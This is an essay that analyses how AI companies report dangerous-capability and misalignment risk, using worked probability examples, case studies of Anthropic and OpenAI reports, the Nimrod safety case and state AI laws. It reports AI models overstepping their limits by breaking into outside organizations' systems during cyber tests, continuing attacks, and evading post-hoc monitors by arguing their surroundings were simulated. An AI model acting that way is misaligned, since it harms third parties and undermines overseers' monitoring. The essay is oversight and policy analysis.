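Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A test catches 70% of the dangerous models and correctly clears 90% of the safe ones. It therefore clears 6 dangerous models and 72 safe ones, so the chance that a model is dangerous despite passing is

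6 / (6 + 72) ≈ 7.7%.

The test is useful, since a pass cuts the risk from 20% to 7.7%. Now suppose the testers prompt the models badly and catch only 40% of the dangerous ones. The test clears 12 dangerous models, and the chance becomes

12 / (12 + 72) ≈ 14.3%.

Either way, the company reports "not crossed". A reader who thinks the test catches 70% of dangerous models will estimate the remaining risk at about half its true level.

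The result also depends on how common dangerous models were to begin with:

| Share of models that are dangerous | Risk after a pass, if the test catches 70% | Risk after a pass, if the test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |

As models become more capable, a pass on the same test means less.

Experts who judge a model's risk to be "low" will also miss some dangerous models, but nobody knows how many. They usually give several reasons, which can make the conclusion look better supported than it is if the reasons share the same errors. For example, when a model passes two tests like the first one, the remaining risk falls to 2.7% if their errors are independent but stays at 7.7% if their errors are the same.

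### Verdicts without an explanation

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, 2025) compared companies' verdicts with their published results. Its main complaint was that companies rarely explained why strong scores were compatible with safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, meaning too easy to be informative. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, without saying what result would have shown that they could already do so.

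Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro after reporting six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic described one biology test as too saturated to rule anything out for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but did not repeat that warning when it reported that its next models were below the test's threshold.

Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. Other researchers reran some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, and the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, but the company's tests had not shown that. Google DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman picked these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem is.

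A narrative report would have made the missing explanations more obvious. OpenAI would have had to explain why a model that outscored experts could not help a novice. It might have had a good answer, since high question scores do not always translate into laboratory success. But a narrative report would not have corrected Meta's 5% figure, because the people writing it would have believed the number. Other researchers caught the error by running the tests again. Researchers can do this only if companies publish enough about their methods, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) still recommended more transparency where reporting was limited.

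Testers can also say that their tests do not support a verdict. METR did this in June 2026, when it could not use its tasks to put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so METR relied partly on the model's mistakes to judge that it probably could not automate long research projects. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended task. Its results also fitted the trend set by earlier models.

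If METR had reported only "not crossed", readers would not have learned that it needed harder tasks. METR's explanation made this clear, but arguments from a trend are least reliable when a model departs from the trend, which is also when a warning matters most.

### The laboratory trial that few people finished

In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, AI made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the core tasks, a result that is easy to mistake for a pass. Participants worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each participant was in.

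When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Treat the trial as a test for models that help novices that much. It catches 36% of them, and suppose it correctly clears 95% of the others. If 20% of models give that much help, the chance that a model does so despite passing is

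12.8 / (12.8 + 76) ≈ 14.4%,

about the same as after the badly prompted test.

The partial results are less reassuring than the main one. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%.

Participants started in June 2025 with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI models including o3 and GPT-4.5. ChatGPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the hardest tasks, so a later model that got these right could remove a major obstacle. People may also have become better at using AI since then. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". But participants didn't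 have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and having to do so would make a real attempt harder.

A narrative report can explain that the trial makes a large gain unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one, while a verdict of "no significant difference" omits both points. But a writer could cite "the largest trial of its kind" as evidence that a 2026 model is safe, even if the trial tested only older models. Companies that cite the trial should say which models it tested.

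### Sixteen employees and a "very low" rating

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", although its tests could no longer show this clearly. Claude Opus 4.6 was at or near the maximum score on most tasks in one set. On another, it scored 0.613, when Anthropic needed a score below 0.6 to rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

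Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with better tools, had a more than 50% chance of becoming a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The company reported that none of them thought so.

METR found that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same result. A "very low" rating needs much stronger evidence than answers of "Unlikely".

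Five people in Anthropic's staff survey initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. It did not follow up in the same way with the 11 people who had given reassuring answers, so it could only find mistakes that overstated the model's capabilities. One heading in the survey referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see", which METR thought might encourage staff to understate what the model could do.

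METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had done so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, but a board member who heard only that METR supported the rating would not have known this.

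METR published two versions of its review. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscounted answer, so it no longer listed the mistake as an issue with the report. METR recommended the original version, which assessed the report as Anthropic had published it.

The test score gave a better warning than the narrative. If Anthropic had relied on the 0.6 limit alone, it would have had to say that it could not rule out the ability. That would probably have been a false alarm, since METR thought Anthropic's conclusion was right and the test designer had set the limit by judgment. The survey question was also pass/fail, with a cutoff at 50%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

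### Filters that were off for 11 months

Anthropic's February report also missed a gap in the company's biology classifiers. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on Claude. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many vendors' checks could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", the relatively unskilled attackers that Anthropic's lower biology threshold covers.

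The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of dangerous requests. The log would therefore have been empty whether or not anyone had asked for help with a weapon. Anthropic has since changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", because the original assessment had not considered these platforms.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic searched the conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

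This is good evidence about the 62, but Anthropic also thought an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors. If 19 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been genuine misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 20% of the time. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

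The gap was in the safeguards, not the model, so a capability verdict would not have revealed it. Staff could have found it by regularly testing every route to the model with a request that the classifiers should block. The contractor platforms would have failed this simple pass/fail test the first time. But the list of routes would have had to include those platforms, which Anthropic had overlooked in its risk report.

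### The break-ins that testing did not predict

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during cyber tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realized its target was real, but warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

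By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own explanations. Its researchers had rerun the models from different points in the incidents, sometimes with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, kept attacking in reruns that made it clearer the internet was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

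Anthropic had also found a fourth incident that its first search missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic did not know about the break-in when it published its February report, which rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those rates may not apply to real systems.

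The incidents also weaken Anthropic's argument that it would probably notice at least one of the many attempts a model would need to cause a catastrophe. thezvi objected that the company had not noticed these break-ins until a similar incident at OpenAI prompted it to look. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all involved a type of traffic in which Anthropic's monitor sampled about 0.2% of model calls. In a separate case, Anthropic discovered some unmonitored agents on a sensitive computing cluster only because one of them had deleted many jobs.

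More monitoring would help, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending it to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. But when Anthropic tried new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the attack because they accepted its argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behavior.

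In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" despite its formal argument. Senior staff disagreed about that decision, according to a review of the draft that Claude wrote at Anthropic's request. The review also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair. Expert judgment therefore gave readers a warning that the formal argument would have left out.

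A capability threshold would have been little help, because Anthropic already knew that Mythos 5 was good at hacking. The incidents showed what it would do with that skill. A pass/fail check of whether the test machines could reach the internet could have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic could also have promised in advance to raise its rating after any unauthorized entry into an outsider's systems. That promise would have settled the argument in August but would not have changed the February rating, because nobody had yet discovered the January break-in.

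### The Nimrod safety case

A long, carefully documented safety argument can fail badly. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire in midair over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started when leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe, according to *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013).

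The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the Haddon-Cave Review in the London Review of Books. Many of the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became largely a paperwork exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

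Thirty years of flying without a catastrophic fire is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A fleet with a 2% chance of such a fire each year would go 30 years without one about 55% of the time (0.98^30). METR used similar evidence when it cited months of public use of Opus 4.6, though it also ran its own tests. AI companies replace their models so quickly that no model has a long safety record, and a clean record for one model is weaker evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

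The wording of Anthropic's February survey suggested the expected answer, and the company double-checked only the answers that differed from it. But Anthropic later corrected one published rating and raised another despite its own argument against doing so. These changes suggest that it did not treat the reports as a formality.

The comparison also fails because the Nimrod's danger was physical. Competent engineers could have inspected the fuel system and the hot pipe, so care would probably have saved the aircraft. Nobody can yet inspect a model and reliably find every harmful tendency, so even a careful AI risk report could miss the danger.

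A pass/fail rule against exposed hot pipes near fuel might have caught the Nimrod's fault. But the review also criticized the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise, and people who already believe an aircraft is safe can tick boxes without looking closely. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, who led a British rail accident inquiry, as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk". AI companies could encourage this thinking by having a separate team argue that the model is dangerous, and by publishing any objections the report's writers could not answer.

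## Which style helps people decide

A report is useful for a decision if different findings would lead its reader to take different actions, and the right ones. Even an accurate report is no use to a board that would release the model regardless of the findings. A reader who acts on a misunderstood word may end up worse off than one who read nothing.

### Two readers of one word

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 units. It is worth taking if the risk of the loss is above 1/20, or 5%. A company reports that the risk is "low". One reader takes that to mean 2%, expects to lose 0.4 units without the precaution, and does nothing. Another takes it to mean 15%, expects to lose 3 units, and takes the precaution. If the company's experts had 10% in mind, the first reader made the wrong choice and would have made the right one if the report had given that number.

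The same figures show how much a clear report is worth. Say that a reader thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The average is 10%, so without a report the reader should take the precaution every time, at a cost of 1. If a report reveals which figure is right, the reader can skip the precaution when the risk is 2%, and the average cost falls to

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7.

The report saves 0.3 units. If the company would call both risks "low", it saves nothing.

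A threshold verdict also saves the full 0.3, as long as the threshold is between 2% and 18%. But different readers face different decisions. If a regulator could avert the same loss by taking the model off the market, at a cost of 6 units, doing so would be worthwhile only when the probability of the loss was above 30%.

| Risk | Verdict, with the threshold at 5% | Board (precaution costs 1) | Regulator (withdrawal costs 6) |
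|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Not crossed | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 10% | Crossed | Act | Do nothing |
| 40% | Crossed | Act | Act |

The board can follow the verdict in all three cases, but the regulator cannot, because "crossed" covers both a risk that justifies withdrawing the model and one that does not. Even an imprecise probability would help both readers. For example, if the company's experts put the risk between 8% and 25%, the board should act and the regulator should not.

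### What readers make of probability words

The best evidence on how people interpret such words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, defines its probability words numerically, so "very likely" means a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 people to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities the words conveyed. Their estimates differed significantly from the panel's definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them.

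Budescu and other colleagues then ran a study in 24 countries and 17 languages, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014). Readers tended to choose probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they underestimated likely events and overestimated unlikely ones. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to each probability term, readers came closer to the intended meanings and distinguished better between the terms.

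AI companies could easily copy this fix, but they would first have to decide what probabilities their words stand for. Anthropic attaches none to "low" and "very low", whereas the climate panel had defined the words its readers misjudged. Readers of risk reports may not err in the same direction as the panel's readers. If they also drift towards 50%, they will overestimate the risk the company meant by "very low" rather than be falsely reassured. But the participants were members of the public reading about climate, not directors deciding on a release. A catastrophe can also be unacceptable at probabilities far below 10%, the upper limit of the panel's "very unlikely".

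### Fixed rules against expert judgment

Probability words matter less if experts are bad at judging the risk. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed nearly 100 studies that compared experts with fixed statistical rules. The rules did at least as well as the experts in almost every study.

In one study, 29 clinicians used personality-test scores from 861 patients to tell psychosis from neurosis. They were right 62% of the time on average, and the best reached 67%. A rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two was right 70% of the time. One reason is that a rule always gives the same answer to the same data, while a tired or distracted expert may not. Experts can also spot exceptions that a rule misses, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular moviegoer at home. But Dawes and colleagues found that experts who were free to override a rule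 saw too many exceptions and made the predictions worse.

Another study suggests that experts are better at rating individual features than at combining them into an overall judgment. Three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 people with Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal. They rated nine features of each biopsy and the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the nine features modestly predicted survival. Anthropic already has red-teamers rate a model's help with weapons from 0 to 4, and it could decide in advance how to combine those ratings with its other results.

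These findings apply only weakly to catastrophic risks from AI, because researchers could check the rules against hundreds of patients whose outcomes they knew. They fitted the Hodgkin's formula to 100 patients and tested it on the other 93. No company has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks that it could use to set a trigger score. A trigger such as "half of the tasks" is therefore also an expert judgment, made earlier and with less knowledge of the model. If the danger is new, nobody knows whether the rule measures the right things.

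Companies have plenty of data on smaller events, such as attempted jailbreaks and misbehavior that a monitor missed. They could use it to fit and test rules the way Dawes and colleagues favored. For the catastrophes themselves, a rule is still useful mainly because it stops experts from weighing the same evidence differently once they learn that one answer would delay a release.

### When a rule is worth writing

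Legal scholars have a similar debate about rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that they differ mainly in timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court works out afterwards what a standard required. A rule therefore takes more work to write, and a standard takes more work to use, because every driver has to guess what it means and every court has to decide.

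Suppose a rule costs 100 units to write and a standard costs 10, while each case costs 1 unit under the rule and 5 under the standard. The rule is cheaper overall once there are more than

(100 − 10) / (5 − 1) = 22.5 cases.

Rules are therefore better for situations that come up often, and standards for rare or unusual ones.

By this reasoning, a company should have a fixed rule for checking that its safety filters are running on every route to a model, since it can do so thousands of times. A detailed rule for automated AI research is harder to justify. Anthropic has applied the July wording of its threshold for such research to only a few models, and once to the whole company, when it told investors in November that it had met the threshold. It had replaced the previous wording after about three months.

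However, Kaplow's argument assumes that somebody neutral applies the standard. When a company promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it also decides afterwards whether it has kept the promise. Court rulings make a vague standard more precise over time, because later drivers and judges can look up what counted as "excessive" speed in earlier cases. A company that judges itself in a confidential memo leaves no record that others can consult. This is a reason to prefer rules even for some rare decisions, unless an outside body applies the standard and publishes its reasons.

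### The commitment that Anthropic withdrew

Outsiders can plan around a threshold only if the company does what it promised when a model crosses it. Anthropic had presented its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that commitment with a list of what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

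The first list keeps the protections against known biological and chemical weapons that Anthropic has used since 2025. The most important item moved to the second list is security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights. GovAI described this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

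Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for the change. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but outsiders cannot plan around this as they could around a promise. Its July policy keeps this position.

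Karnofsky, who had set out the idea of if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. He argued that he had never meant these policies to make one company stop while others carried on. He thought Anthropic could not reach the next level of security without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be the same. Because crossing a threshold would have been so damaging, he felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed it and that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. As an employee, he has an interest in defending the company, so his admission of this pressure, which counts against Anthropic, is more credible.

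Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. Once a company can no longer show that the risk is low, it may still be unable for a long time to show that it is high. Nine months after Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high. He expected others to see a pause during such a period as crying wolf. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, because staff had rallied around the effort to resist jailbreaks but saw the next level of security as hopeless.

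Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI at first reacted badly to the change. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which the company admits an unacceptable risk but justifies releasing the model anyway would not cause the same alarm. They feared other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return. They pointed out that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They ended up more positive because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise it would not keep.

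Mowshowitz also gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise, and did not think it should pause merely because it had once said it would. But he thought people should trust the company less, because its employees had told skeptics that the conditions for a pause were clear, and Anthropic had benefited when people believed them. He worried that Anthropic could now excuse almost any release by saying "our competitors are worse". He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

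The old promise was more useful to a government only if Anthropic would have kept it. Otherwise, a government that relied on it would have prepared for a pause that never came. Under the new policy, a government learns less about what will happen after a model crosses a threshold, but what it learns is more likely to be true. The government also has one new event to watch for. If Anthropic judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry and goes ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The report must also describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

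### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

OpenAI kept its written commitments, but in February 2026 it had to defend how it interpreted one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) covers a coding model, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to protect the company against its own model, for instance if the model deceives its developers or sabotages their research.

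A table in OpenAI's framework lists the risks of a High cyber model in one column and the safeguards in another. The safeguards column includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column includes a much larger volume of ordinary cyberattacks and the possibility that a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring and containment. The second risk applies "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

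OpenAI said the condition in the risk column was meant to apply to the safeguards too. It called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

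The text supports the Midas Project's interpretation more than OpenAI's, though not decisively. It lists the safeguard as a requirement for a High cyber model, without a condition. But the column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so they could reasonably apply only where the matching risk exists. AI Lab Watch, which had no model at stake, read the table in 2025, long before the dispute, and concluded, as the Midas Project did, that a High cyber model "probably" triggered these safeguards.

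OpenAI's explanation is also inconsistent about missing evidence. The company had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer tasks, and on the judgment of its experts. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence that the model had it. If it had applied the cybersecurity rule to both, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

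As a safeguard, OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months, and it thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. But the monitoring could catch misbehavior only after it had happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report that the framework describes. Whether the release broke the framework therefore depends on whether the requirement applied. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing one sentence of the framework before the release, but it still uses the same version.

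The question came up again in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that a model had clearly acted on its own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about that. It paused some training in August and later declared Astra Critical.

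OpenAI therefore slowed down at roughly the point where its framework called for it, which is some evidence that such promises can affect behavior. But OpenAI also decides when a model is Critical and what safeguards would be enough to end the halt. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusion on which actions the framework requires, encourages or merely allows. The events of 2026 suggest that the paper was right about the wording but too pessimistic about what OpenAI would do under pressure.

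### What regulators can use

These disputes matter more now that the law can hold companies to their own frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main state laws, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers the proposals in Congress.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main duties or powers |
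|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Companies publish a framework, follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Companies publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |
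| EU code of practice | A voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Companies define risk tiers and report to regulators on why they consider a model's risk acceptable |
| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Proposed in Congress | A federal regulator could block dangerous models |

A regulator can enforce a law like SB 53 only if companies' promises are specific enough to check. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, but, as Johnston said, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported a second complaint from the Midas Project in September. OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control, in the framework it wrote to satisfy regulators. The system cards for Astra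 and two earlier releases did not include these tiers.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and it may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. But anyone could see that it had not published them, whereas the February complaint depended on how to read two columns of a table. A promise to publish a tier is easy to enforce, but publishing the tier does not make a model safer.

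A regulator also has to check that a company's conclusion covers the harms that the law covers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's framework for regulators includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, in line with California's definition. A model could be very unlikely to kill thousands of people and still have a substantial chance of contributing to an incident that kills 100. California would learn little about the second risk if OpenAI reported only that it had minimized the first.

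California's biggest case so far does not depend on a threshold. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported in November that the state had sued OpenAI over its safety claims and its development of dangerous models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and containment, broke its own policies, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

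If the state wins, companies will have less to gain from vague wording. A company can avoid breaking a threshold by never setting one, but a general ban on misleading the public also applies to a reassuring paragraph. Enforcing such a ban is slow, though, and mostly happens after the harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

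Incident reports and audits require different information. A 72-hour deadline is useful only if staff can tell quickly whether they must report an event, so the law has to define reportable events in advance, much as a company defines a threshold. Illinois's auditors will easily be able to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but to judge whether a risk is "low", they will need the unredacted evidence and a definition of "low".

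The proposals in Congress would go furthest, because they would let the government block a model. A regulator with that power could not simply accept a company's finding that a model has not crossed its threshold, since the company chose that threshold for its own purposes. The regulator would need its own threshold, published in advance so that developers can plan and courts can review its decisions. It would also need the argument and evidence behind the company's finding to judge whether the model crosses the regulator's threshold.

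The burden of proof would matter as much as the threshold. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the developer would presumably have to show that the model is safe enough. If the government had to act to block a release, it would probably have to show that the model is dangerous. A doubtful case like model M would probably stay off the market if it needed approval, but go on sale if the government had to prove it was dangerous.

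## Reports that combine thresholds with argued judgment

Most leading companies already publish both threshold verdicts and argued judgments, but they rarely explain which takes priority when the two conflict. A company can combine them in several ways, each of which fixes only some problems.

### A trigger that calls for an argument

In the simplest combination, a company must write a full risk assessment whenever a model reaches an early-warning trigger. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work roughly like this. Anthropic's version doesn't use a score. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

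A false alarm then leads to an extra report rather than months of delay, so the company can use a sensitive trigger. In the 40-task example, a trigger of 16 caught 98% of the more capable models but also flagged 79% of the weaker ones. That many false alarms would be hard to justify if each one required expensive new safeguards, but it is tolerable when the company only has to write a report.

The exact trigger score therefore matters less. But the company can still conclude whatever it likes in the assessment, and it may be able to avoid writing one if the trigger is vague. Anthropic, for example, decides for itself when a model is "significantly" more capable. It also has a rule that is easier to check, which requires its next risk report to include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

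A stricter design applies the safeguards themselves by default, until somebody makes a good enough argument that the model does not need them. Weak testing no longer helps the company, because its own staff must show that the safeguards are unnecessary. The "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends at each threshold works similarly, but Anthropic's own executives decide what counts as strong. The default can also become permanent if nobody can devise a test that would justify lifting it, as has happened for known biological weapons.

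### "Less than a factor of 2", restated

A company can also keep its verdict and add a probability, along with the views of staff who disagree. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Anthropic's August finding on automated research shows how a company could make such a claim more precise.

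The public version gave only "less than a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic privately thought its estimate of just below two was more likely too high than too low, so it must have put the chance that the true figure was above the estimate at under 50%, and the chance that it was above two lower still. But Anthropic also called it "plausible" that the figure exceeded two, so it presumably didn't think the chance was tiny.

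All the other numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose Anthropic's experts settle on an estimate of 1.8, with a 90% range from 1.2 to 2.4. If their uncertainty roughly follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation is

(2.4 − 1.8) / 1.645 ≈ 0.36,

and two is about 0.55 standard deviations above the estimate. The chance that the true figure is above two is then about 29%, or roughly 30%.

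The company also has to say what it will do at that probability. Suppose an outside review costs 1 unit and the full safeguards cost 5, and that each would prevent 10 units of harm if the company has crossed the threshold. The review is worthwhile when the chance of a crossing is above 1/10, or 10%, and the safeguards are worthwhile when it is above 5/10, or 50%. The company could then write:

> We estimate that our research in mid-July was 1.8 times as fast as it would have been without AI, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.4. We think there is a 30% chance that the true figure was above 2. Two of our nine assessors put that chance above 50%, because they gave more weight to our most recent models. Under the rule we published in May, a chance above 10% requires outside review of this finding, and a chance above 50% requires the full safeguards.

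This paragraph reveals nothing about how the company trains its models. It also lets readers see whether a disagreement matters. In November, METR's overall judgment was an acceleration of about two, which would imply a chance of roughly 50% by METR's own baseline. Under the invented rule, raising the estimate from 30% to 45% would change nothing, while raising it to 55% would require the full safeguards.

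Anthropic and METR measured Anthropic's pace at different times and against different baselines. According to Benzinga, Anthropic compared its pace in August with the pace it would have had without AI. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October with its earlier pace.

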